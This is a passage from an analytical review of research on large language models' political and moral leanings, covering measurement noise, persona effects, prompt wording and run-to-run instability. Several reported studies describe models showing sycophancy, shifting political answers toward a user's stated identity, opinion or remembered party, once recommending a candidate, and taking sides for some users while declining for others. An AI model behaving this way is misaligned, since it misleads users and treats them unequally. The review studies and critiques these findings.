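This check does not rule out that some models just use more of the scale than others, but another of their tests gives stronger evidence against that explanation. They predicted each model's idiosyncrasies on one scale from its idiosyncrasies on the other 13, then tried the same prediction with other models' idiosyncrasies. The model's own idiosyncrasies explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variation. If models differed only in how much they stretched a shared pattern, another model's idiosyncrasies should have worked about as well. The models therefore seem to have had consistent and distinctive ways of rating words.

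The morality scale had an unusually large general bias, meaning that some models gave higher ratings than others regardless of the word. It was also the only scale that ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Models rated how far they agreed that they related the word to morality, rules or anything else that governs their behaviour. A general tendency to agree could therefore explain much of the bias, as it may have for the models that took the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

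However, two models could both rate "abortion" as closely related to morality while taking opposite stances on whether it should be legal. The 16.9% comes from ratings of words, so it doesn't show how much of a model's answers to policy questions, such as those on taxes or the death penalty, is its own. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the idiosyncrasies persist when words appear in context and whether they predict the models' behavior.

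A classifier can also tell models apart without revealing anything about their stances. Kriegmair and Wulff describe an earlier classifier that identified with 97% accuracy which model had written a text, even after paraphrasing. It relied mainly on characteristic phrases and formatting.

### When noise exceeds the differences between models

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) used real survey questions and found much less reason for confidence. They gave 12 models ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. The questions included how justifiable abortion is, how important God is in the respondent's life and how proud the respondent is of their nationality.

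For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{models}}}$$

The first term, *σ*<sub>seed</sub>, is the standard deviation of the model's answers to the same prompt, given ten times. The second, *σ*<sub>prompt</sub>, is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the system prompt. The denominator is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 means the model's own answers vary more than the 12 models' averages do.

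The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers to calculate it. The median was 0.87. The highest ratio, 5.56, was for AceGPT, a small model developed for Arabic speakers, on abortion.

Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which arranges countries by their survey answers. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. All ten models that answered enough questions were in the self-expression half, as earlier research would suggest. But their exact positions depended on the prompt's tone. Changing it from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, about the distance between some countries. Qwen2.5 3B moved the least, by at most 0.11 units.

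These results are good evidence that a single answer can be a poor guide to how a model differs from others. But the figure of 49 is partly a result of the formula, because Nguyen and Ahmad added the two standard deviations, which they describe as a conservative upper bound. The usual method for independent sources of noise is to square the standard deviations, add them, and take the square root. If both standard deviations are 0.5 and the models' averages vary by 0.8, the ratio is 1.25 by the first method and 0.88 by the second. Applying the second method to their published figures would reduce the number of pairs with a ratio above 1 from 49 to about 37, still almost a third.

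The prompts also differed in more than wording. Each assigned a mild persona, such as "an average human being", "an individual" or "a world citizen", and some of the combative ones told the model to be bold or frank. A model that answers a question about God differently as an average human being than as a world citizen may be following its instructions, so some of the "noise" could be a sensible response to a different request.

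The ratio also compares a model with other models, not with the question's answer scale. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the denominator would be close to zero and even tiny variations would produce a high ratio, though the models could still share a clear stance. A low ratio can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, because the models differed widely. Yet 25 of the 29 other prompts produced a different answer from its answer to the first prompt. Those changes were mostly small, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

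Nine of the 12 models were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Their median ratio was 1.05, compared with 0.46 for the three commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude. The figure for Claude is probably too low, because the researchers ran it at deterministic settings and so recorded no variation between repeats. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six questions and the smaller GPT-4o mini's on only two.

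### When the model explains almost everything

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* defends comparisons between models by citing *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance and the phrasing of the prompt under 2%. That study used the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values, three similar online tests with nine scales in total.

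In one experiment, 26 models took each test ten times with an identical prompt. Differences between models accounted for 88 to 96% of the variance in scores, depending on the scale. In a second experiment, seven models took each test once with each of ten opening phrases, such as "What is your view on the following proposition" or "Give your verdict on the following proposition". Differences between models accounted for 96 to 99% of the variance on eight of the nine scales and 73% on the ninth, which measures attitudes to authority. Differences between phrases accounted for at most 2% on any scale.

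The results from Sakhawat and colleagues and from Nguyen and Ahmad can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The most important difference is that Nguyen and Ahmad examined single answers, while Sakhawat and colleagues examined scores for whole tests. Random changes in individual answers largely cancel out when the answers are added up, so a consistent lean can still show in the total.

Suppose models' general leans have a standard deviation of 0.4 points per question, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.8. On a single question, differences in lean account for only 20% of the variance. Averaging 62 questions, the number in the Political Compass, reduces the noise to about 0.10, so differences in lean account for 94% of the variance. The same answers would fail Nguyen and Ahmad's test but easily pass Sakhawat and colleagues'.

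Averaging also removes most of the idiosyncrasy. Models A, B and C in the earlier example have average scores of 5, 4 and 3, which show only their general biases. A high share of variance for whole-test scores therefore doesn't show that a model has its own stance on any particular question. The stable difference could even be a response style, unless the test's scoring cancels that style out.

The prompts differed too. Sakhawat and colleagues changed only one line of a long prompt, which included an introduction about academic research and strict rules for the format of the answer. The economic scores of the seven newer models they tested varied with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 points. With much the same set of phrases, Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's economic score could move by 1.7 points. Newer models may be less sensitive to small changes, or the strict format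 may have reduced the variation. Sakhawat and colleagues did not vary the language, the other instructions or the answer format, so their results do not show that prompts hardly matter.

These models are larger and less erratic than most of Nguyen and Ahmad's, which probably explains more of the gap than the one outlier does. Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 on the Political Compass's economic scale, while the other six scored between −2.5 and −6.3. Including Grok greatly increases the variation between models, but without it, differences between models would still account for about 97% of the variance, compared with 99% with it.

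The formulas also exaggerate the contrast. A share of variance is calculated from squared standard deviations, which makes the larger source look more dominant. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.33, but differences between the models account for 90% of the variance.

Researchers can place some trust in a long questionnaire to rank models from left to right, but to find a model's stance on abortion they need more than one answer, preferably to more than one wording of the question. Repeating a single prompt can't remove the effect of its wording. Suppose a model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points due to wording and 0.5 points due to chance. Averaging 100 answers to one version of the question leaves a standard error of about 0.8 points, while averaging one answer to each of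 ten versions leaves about 0.3.

A stable score can also measure something other than the trait it is named for. In the seven-model experiment, the Political Compass's libertarian–authoritarian scale had almost no correlation with SapplyValues' authority scale (0.03) but a correlation of 0.72 with its cultural progressivism scale. The economic scales of the three tests agreed much better. A model that reliably scores as "libertarian" on the Political Compass may therefore mainly hold culturally progressive views.

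### How similar the models are

The share of variance explained by the model doesn't measure how large the differences between models are. If models differ by 0.3 points and repeated runs by 0.1, the model explains 90% of the variance, but the models may still have similar politics. In Sakhawat and colleagues' repeated runs, 25 of the 26 models were in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass.

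*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that 19 leading models from different families agreed with each other more than politicians from the same party did on the Swiss Smartvote questionnaire. The average agreement was 92.3% between two models and 88.6% between two politicians. However, the agreement score is based on squared differences, so mild answers look similar even when they are on opposite sides. Two respondents who answer "rather yes" and "rather no" score 75%, while "yes" and "no" score 0%. If models choose the milder options more often than politicians do, they will appear to agree more. The two averages correspond to typical differences of about 28 and 34 points on a 100-point answer scale, a smaller contrast than the comparison with parties suggests.

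Models' answers also shift in similar ways when the language of the prompt changes. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from five countries write about 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they measured where supposedly neutral passages fell between passages for and against. The language of the prompt explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation in these positions as the choice of model. The average of the other ten models predicted each model's pattern across languages and topics fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.61.

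Amayuelas and colleagues also compared passages written for and against the same position, and judged 14.5% of the pairs to be uneven. The uneven pairs were mostly about gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance was in the same direction for every model. A user who saw it in one chatbot might attribute it to that company's politics, even though the models share it.

Models with similar political positions can have very different response habits. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* gave seven models a questionnaire with a neutral option. With no persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose "neutral" 81.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 6.4%. These rates had little relation to the models' political positions. Two models can have the same overall score near the centre, one because it rarely takes sides and the other because its left-wing and right-wing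 answers balance.

### Whether the persona or the model matters more

Researchers who assign personas to models disagree about how much the underlying model matters. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability*, the choice of persona affected political scores far more than the choice of model did. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, found the same in a study of symptoms of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, found that the model mattered more than the persona in a simulated social network.

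| Study | What the researchers measured | Variance due to persona | Variance due to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* | Economic score on a political test | 88% | 2.5% |
| *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* | Score for progressive or traditional views | 93% | 0.7% |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | Self-reported ADHD symptoms | 92.3% | 0.3% |
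| Roytburg and Ippolito | Comments per post, two models in the network | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| Roytburg and Ippolito | Comments per post, four models in the network | 5.6% | 31.7% |

The shares of variance attributed to models and personas depend heavily on how different the personas are. Suppose several models' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the personas' scores have a standard deviation of 5, personas will account for 96% of the variance. If the personas' standard deviation is only 0.3, the models will account for 92%, even though the differences between the models are the same.

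*Auditing Alignment Controllability* used 12 political personas, from moderate to extreme, each described in 70 to 250 words. Sakhawat and colleagues used none, so there was much less besides the choice of model to make answers differ. *Auditing Alignment Controllability* gives this as the reason for the two studies' opposite results. It also argues that the choice of model did not have to have a small effect in its own study, since a model that refused to play the roles would have stood out.

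The ADHD result was easy to predict because the prompts described people with low, moderate or high levels of symptoms, and the models then filled in a questionnaire about those symptoms. Average scores for the three personas were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 out of 36. This shows that models follow such descriptions consistently, but it is not evidence about political or moral stances.

Even when the choice of model explains very little of the variance in scores, models can play the same role quite differently. With the moderate ADHD persona, the average score was 15.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.1 for GPT OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' calculation had no separate term for combinations of model and persona, so differences that appear only with certain personas counted as unexplained variation. *Auditing Alignment Controllability* included such a term, which accounted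 for 8.4% of the variance in economic scores and 5.1% in scores for progressive or traditional views, three to seven times as much as the model alone. A model's default score is therefore a poor guide to how far its score will move when it is given a role.

The models tended to change their answers on the same questions. *Auditing Alignment Controllability* compared how each model's answers to 70 questions changed when it received the most authoritarian persona. The average rank correlation between two models' changes was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a moderate authoritarian persona, so differences between models were easier to see when the persona was less extreme. Researchers looking for what is specific to a model would do better with mild personas or none.

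Roytburg and Ippolito measured how many comments AI agents' posts received from other agents, rather than the agents' answers to a questionnaire. They built small social networks of 20 to 40 agents, each with a persona based on a real account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They rotated five open-weight models among the agents so that the same persona ran on different models.

Agents powered by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received the most comments in 94% of the runs with two or three models that included it, whatever their personas. Agents powered by Mistral's Magistral Small received unusually few. The share of the variance explained by the model rose as networks included more models, probably in part because of which models were selected. Every network with four models contained both gpt-oss and Magistral, the most and least popular, while many networks with fewer models lacked one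 or both.

The number of comments a post attracts does not measure stance, and it could depend more on style than content. Roytburg and Ippolito used vocabulary and similar features to identify an agent's underlying model with 92% accuracy and its persona with 33% accuracy, though the latter was still 14 times better than chance. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had other models rate the ADHD symptoms in agents' stories about a working day. The persona accounted for 89.5% of the variance in those ratings and the agents' underlying model for 2.6%. A role can apparently determine much of what a model writes about without changing many of its writing habits, so a recognisable style is poor evidence that a model has kept its own opinions.

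## How answers change with who seems to be asking

In the comparisons so far, the prompt gave the model a persona to play, with a statement like "You are a conservative Republican." A prompt can also describe the person asking, as in "I am a conservative Republican." Researchers call it sycophancy if the model's answers then move towards what such a user would presumably like to hear. A default prompt includes neither kind of statement, but the model may still answer as though a particular kind of person were asking.

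Survey researchers have long known that people also answer differently depending on how they perceive the interviewer, a problem called interviewer effects. In 1988, for example, Anderson, Silver and Abramson studied how the interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers to questions about race in national election surveys.

### "I am" and "you are"

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts beginning "I am" and prompts beginning "You are". Each prompt described the leader of a parliamentary group, and ChatGPT-3.5 then responded to 418 statements from Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. The table shows how many percentage points the model's agreement with that leader's party rose above its default level.

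| Leader's party | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| Greens | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| FDP (liberal) | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| CDU-CSU (conservative) | 8.7 | 13.1 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 11.3 | 12.7 |

The average rise was about 9 points for both. The model may have adapted to a user as strongly as it played a role, or it may have also treated "I am" as the start of a role. Batzner and colleagues prefer the word "personalization" to "sycophancy", because a questionnaire can't show that the model's answers were meant to flatter.

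In newer models, the effects of the model's persona and of information about the user look more separate. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a political persona and information about the user. The persona strongly affected where the models' answers fell between left and right, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the information about the user moved those answers.

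### The same questions from different askers

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. It used the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 Pew poll questions with known answers from Democrats and Republicans.

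The models first answered every question with no information about the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the Compass, the quiz and the 500 poll questions that most divide the parties, under six conditions. One opening was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another began "As a progressive Democrat" instead. In three others, the asker was a researcher at a university, a progressive think tank or a conservative think tank. The sixth condition had no opening. The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses.

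For each poll question, the Wasserstein distance showed which party's answers the model's answer was closer to. The table gives the range across the six models on the 500 partisan questions.

| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Not described | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

With the conservative asker, five of the six models also moved to the right half of the Political Compass, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed in the left half. The think-tank researchers had smaller effects in the same directions, and the university researcher changed each model's share by no more than 5 points. Running the main conditions three more times, and once at temperature 0, gave much the same results, so chance does not explain them.

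A left-right score from one prompt therefore describes a model's answers to one kind of asker. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that researchers vary the asker, as survey methodologists do with interviewers, and report how much the score changes.

### Does the default prompt imply a left-leaning asker?

Törnberg and Schimmel go further and infer that models treat the default prompt as coming from someone who wants left-leaning answers, and that part of the left lean found in earlier research is therefore sycophancy towards the researcher. This would explain why describing the asker as progressive changed answers so little. By their main measure, the conservative opening moved answers eight times as far as the progressive one.

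But a ceiling effect would produce the same asymmetry, because a model that already gives left-leaning answers to most questions has little room to move further left, regardless of who seems to be asking. The progressive opening raised the share of questions with answers closer to Democrats' by 10 to 17 points, while the conservative opening lowered it by 28 to 62 points. The conservative opening still had the larger effect, but the ratio was far below eight to one.

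The eightfold figure comes from distances, which leave even less room for leftward movement. Each model gave one answer per question in the main run, and one answer can't match a group whose members disagree. If Democrats split 60/30/10/0 over four options, a model that picks the first option is at a distance of 0.17 from them, and every other option is further away. A progressive asker cannot bring the model any closer if it already picks the first option by default. Averaged over the four runs, the progressive opening did not change the models' distance from Democrats. A ratio with a denominator so close to zero is not very meaningful.

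A follow-up with the 30 most partisan questions provides more direct evidence. Before answering, the models had to name the option they thought the asker wanted to hear. With no asker described, they named the option most typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% of the time for a conservative one.

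We would expect this if the models' answers followed from an assumption about the asker, but also if a model that was going to pick the Democratic option named it as the expected one for that reason. Models' reports about themselves can differ from the process that produces their answers, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, so the 75% doesn't show whether the assumption or the answer came first.

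Another of their checks fits the argument poorly. When the models described the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format. But the average rating of that person's politics was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), which Törnberg and Schimmel call slightly left of centre, though it is 0.1 below the midpoint of 4.

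They also report that models with a stronger left lean by default moved further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of +0.80. They take this as a sign of accommodation, since a model with firm left-wing views should resist. However, the default lean is part of both quantities. In simplified form, let *b* be how far left a model is by default and *c* how far left it is with the conservative asker, so that the shift is *b* − *c*. If *b* and *c* are completely unrelated, the correlation between the lean and the shift is still

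$$r = \frac{\sigma_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2}}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation across models. With equal standard deviations, this is 0.71. The correlation also rests on six models, so its 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.98.

The correlation also does not rule out that the models treated the opening as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. If they all complied and ended up in roughly the same place, those that started furthest left would have moved the most. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably accounts for some of the shift.

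The best test of the paper's argument is an exploratory one, in which the models were given the 30 partisan questions again, this time presented as coming from a student with civics homework, a retiree filling in a postal survey, or "an ordinary American". If the models leaned left mainly because they assumed a progressive researcher was asking, the retiree should have received noticeably more conservative answers.

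| Asker | Average change in distance from Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | −0.067 |
| Student | −0.008 |
| Retiree | +0.032 |
| Ordinary American | +0.035 |
| Conservative Republican | +0.469 |

The answers barely changed. GPT-5 was a partial exception, with a change of 0.14 for the "ordinary American", while four of the other models changed by 0.025 or less. Describing the asker as a retiree or an "ordinary American" may also suggest mildly conservative views, in which case even these small shifts are overestimates.

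The results therefore fit better with a real default lean, which a partisan asker can easily override, than with a lean produced mainly to suit the researcher. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt. They doubt that anyone can write a neutral prompt, because any wording may suggest something about its writer.

### The user's identity and the user's opinion

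A user who writes "As a conservative Republican" tells a model which group they belong to but not what they think about the question. In August 2026, Fu and colleagues separated these two kinds of information. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides, and had 13 models write an opinion on the item. The prompt included a profile of the user's political group, a first-person argument with no sign of who was making it, both, or neither. Three models, two of which were among the 13 tested, scored the responses from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

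All 13 models moved towards the side associated with the user's group. Most also moved towards a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to one tended to respond least to the other. Each figure below is the gap between a model's average shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users or opinions.

| Model | Gap by identity | Gap by opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
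| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's stated opinion, so it would look unusually independent on a sycophancy test based only on opinions. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two gaps was −0.76.

When the prompt included both the user's identity and an argument, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Sometimes identity had the larger effect. For example, when a user from the group "Committed Conservatives" made a left-wing argument, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B still moved almost 7 points to the right. The judge models agreed less in these combined cases, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

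Fu and colleagues describe a model's adjustment to a user's identity as stereotyping, because the model must infer what a member of the user's group would think. Their prompts made this easy, since the profiles came from a Pew study of political groups and included political as well as demographic details. The prompt also told the model that it was providing an analysis for this user, which could reasonably be read as a request to write something the user would find relevant.

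Responses also showed fewer signs of bias when the user gave an identity than when the user gave an opinion. The judges found that responses omitted one side's facts in 9% of cases with no information about the user, 20% with an identity and 28% with an opinion. A reader would therefore find it harder to notice a change caused by the user's identity.

A model tends to be more sycophantic when a user argues for a side than when the user asks for the model's view. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models on 38 topics and found a median sycophancy rate of 50% when the user asked directly and 79% when the user argued for a side. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates were only 5% and 8%.

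### Answering some users and refusing others

A model could also treat users unequally by taking a position for some and declining to for others, which average answers may not show. In 2026, Timoneda looked for both this and shifts in the average answer in 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. The user revealed a view on a topic over several turns of small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda randomly assigned each user's view and kept the users otherwise identical.

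The table shows the results on abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Users were of five types, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and the last column gives the lowest and highest average answer that any type received.

| Model | Answers that took no position | Range of average answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8–8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1–8.2 |
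| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7–8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1–4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate when it answered |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of those to everyone else. An average of its stances would hide this difference. For most of the other models, the range of stances comes from the few answers that took a side, which may not be typical of what the model would have written for other users.

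GPT-5.5's results are more reliable, and they bear on Törnberg and Schimmel's asymmetry. Its default answer averaged 6.8, which left room to move in both directions. It rose by about 1.6 points at the liberal end and fell by about 2 at the conservative end. The comparison is rough because the default figure covers only the first answer in each conversation. But the ceiling explanation predicts this near-symmetry for a model that doesn't start close to one end.

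The topic mattered as much as the user. Timoneda included one question with nothing at stake, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all six models adapted their answers to the user's taste. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every type of user essentially the same answer. The pizza answers show that the models that refused to take sides on abortion were able to adapt to the user, so Timoneda concludes that their restraint is a policy, which may come from deliberate rules or from training.

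### ChatGPT's memory before the midterms

Many chatbots now store information from earlier conversations, which may reveal a user's politics even if the user doesn't state them before asking a question. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 38 American students a chatbot to use for two weeks. The students then rated how well political explanations reflected their own views.

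Only some of the explanations drew on the student's conversation history. The history made a difference only where the model could infer the student's politics correctly. GPT-4.1 Mini did so at least roughly for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. In those cases, explanations that drew on the history matched the student's views better by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

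In the audit that Tameez summarised, researchers from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project tested the consumer version of ChatGPT just before the November 2026 midterms. They recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent ChatGPT questions about candidates, the administration, local election news and voting through each user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, without information about the memory setting, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

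When memory was on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The only two outright endorsements of a candidate came with memory on. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

The laboratory shifts are much larger. The units differ, but they can be roughly converted by assuming that a model's lean varies across questions along a bell curve and that a conservative asker moves the whole curve. A fall from 71% to 43% in the share of questions on which the model is closer to Democrats is then a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a fall from 76% to 14% is about 1.8. By this estimate, the effects that Törnberg and Schimmel found were 7 to 18 times the size of Princeton's.

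Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how much the model knew about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel stated the asker's party immediately before each question. The Princeton team never told ChatGPT a user's party, and some users may never have revealed it in earlier conversations. If ChatGPT could infer the politics of only half the users, and memory had no effect on its answers to the rest, an average shift of 0.10 across all users would mean a shift of 0.20 for those whose politics it could infer.

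The tasks also differed. Törnberg and Schimmel required a choice between fixed options on the questions that most divide the parties, while many of Princeton's questions were requests for information, such as what had happened at a rally. ChatGPT also has instructions that the developer interface lacks. Even with memory off, the model can often see a user's name and approximate location, so the Princeton figure measures only the effect of memory.

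Answers to individual users can also change a lot even when the average change is small. In one of the Princeton examples, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote in the Senate race. The answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer scored −3. But ChatGPT's answers also vary when the same question is repeated with the same setting, so one pair of answers can't show that memory caused the change.

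## Whether the same question gets the same answer again

ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. Researchers who want to attribute a difference to the asker, a persona or a new model therefore need to know how much the answers vary anyway. Even when the question keeps its meaning, the answer can change because of chance, the wording, the order of the options or questions, the language, or an update to the model or the product around it.

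### Sending an identical prompt twice

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a null test, in which the researcher collects two samples of answers from one unchanged model and compares them as though they came from two models. Any gap between the samples is noise. Kaplan cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also asked the same version twice and reported that the answers differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Without that baseline, a 5% change between versions would be hard to interpret.

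Models' answers can vary a lot between runs even at a temperature of 0. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, cites an experiment in which models' accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs at that setting. Consumer chatbots can vary more. Another team gave three of them prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine, and up to 53% of the prompts produced responses of different accuracy when repeated in new chats.

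### Five chatbots, twice a day for a month

Vasilyev measured several kinds of variation at once, using the chat interfaces that ordinary people use. The five configurations were Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Each configuration answered the same questions twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. It scored 40 actions by US presidents, from Barack Obama to Donald Trump's second term, on a scale from −5 to +5 for their effect on the flourishing of the US population over 50 years. It also scored 15 hypothetical reforms, such as enlarging the House of Representatives, from 1 to 5. This produced 16,500 judgments, each with a confidence rating and a short comment.

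Each run used a new temporary chat. The order of the items changed daily, but the two runs each day used the same order and therefore the same prompt. The table gives the average absolute difference between two scores for the same action.

| Comparison | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27–0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46–0.62 (Mistral about 1.0) |
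| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67–0.88 (the two Opus settings 0.38) |

The scores are whole numbers, so a difference of 0.3 could mean that three scores in ten moved by one point and the rest stayed the same. For all the chatbots except Mistral, waiting almost a month changed the scores less than switching to another company's chatbot did. The pattern was similar for the reforms, where scores differed by 0.21 to 0.43 points between runs on the same day and by 0.41 to 0.86 between configurations.

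Most of the change over time appeared within a day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, and over the next 24 days the difference usually grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14. One day's news can hardly change a judgment about a law from 2010, so Vasilyev attributes the initial difference mainly to the new order of the items. This is plausible, but the order and the date always changed together. A third daily run with the items in a different order would have separated their effects.

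Two different configurations gave the same action ratings with opposite signs in 4.3% of pairs and ratings more than one point apart in 12%. When asked again on the same day, the Claude models changed the sign of their rating less than 1% of the time. Gemini did so almost 4% of the time, about as often as two different configurations disagreed on the sign.

These figures are low partly because the 40 actions, which Claude Opus 5 helped to select, were chosen as the most consequential, and few of them have effects that a model would score near zero. The expanded admission of migrants under President Biden was an exception. Of its 300 scores, 54% were positive, 29% negative and 17% zero, so two scores drawn at random would have opposite signs 31% of the time. The average over 40 actions doesn't show how stable the answer to a question like that is.

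### Three changes behind the interface

Vasilyev also found three occasions when a chatbot's answers changed, either for days or permanently, with little or no sign of the change on the screen.

On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new interface. The release notes described the migration, but the app showed little more than a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one. After the move, Mistral's comments became three to four times longer, its average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the average size of its action scores, ignoring the sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Its scores also moved closer to the other chatbots' average, from 0.85 points away to 0.51, so Mistral would have looked more unusual in a test in early September than in one in October.

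Claude Sonnet 5 normally gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and its average score for the reforms was 3.41 instead of 3.67. Its scores for the presidential actions barely changed. Anthropic may have been serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five of the seven days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. It scored 8% of actions as zero at one effort setting and 14% at the other, up from its usual 2.5% or less. Vasilyev picked out these five days after seeing the data, which can make a chance cluster look meaningful. But a comparison of all the days before the release with all the days after it still found significant differences on 11 of 12 measures. Sonnet gave the unusual cutoff on three of those five days, so the two episodes may have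 had a common cause at Anthropic.

### Why agreement doesn't make the judgments correct or neutral

All five configurations ranked the four administrations in the same order. The average scores were +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for those of Trump's first term and −2.95 for those of his second. This agreement shouldn't be treated as a verdict from five independent experts.

The experts were not independent, because three of the five configurations came from Anthropic and different companies train their models on similar text. Errors that the models share don't make them disagree. Suppose each model's error on an action has a part common to all the models, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a part of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Two models would then differ by about 0.6 points on average, although each would be wrong by about 1.6 points on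 average.

All the models also read the same descriptions, some of which included a judgment of the action. The description of the first Trump administration's pandemic response began "Downplaying of the virus", while the one for Biden's vaccination campaign credited it with saving several hundred thousand lives. The prompt also named the administration responsible for each action. Vasilyev did not test whether removing the name or changing the wording would change the scores. The averages also depend on which actions are on the list, and one of the tested models had helped choose them.

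Vasilyev accepts that "robustness is not correctness", since nobody knows the correct answers about a law's effects over 50 years. Neutrality is also different from correctness. If one president's actions really did more harm than another's, an accurate model would have to score them lower, and giving both the same score would be even-handed but wrong. We can't tell from the five chatbots' agreement whether their scores are accurate or whether they are neutral.

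### When a reworded question counts as the same question

Vasilyev used one wording throughout. Studies of reworded questions have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because researchers disagree about what must stay the same for a model to count as consistent.

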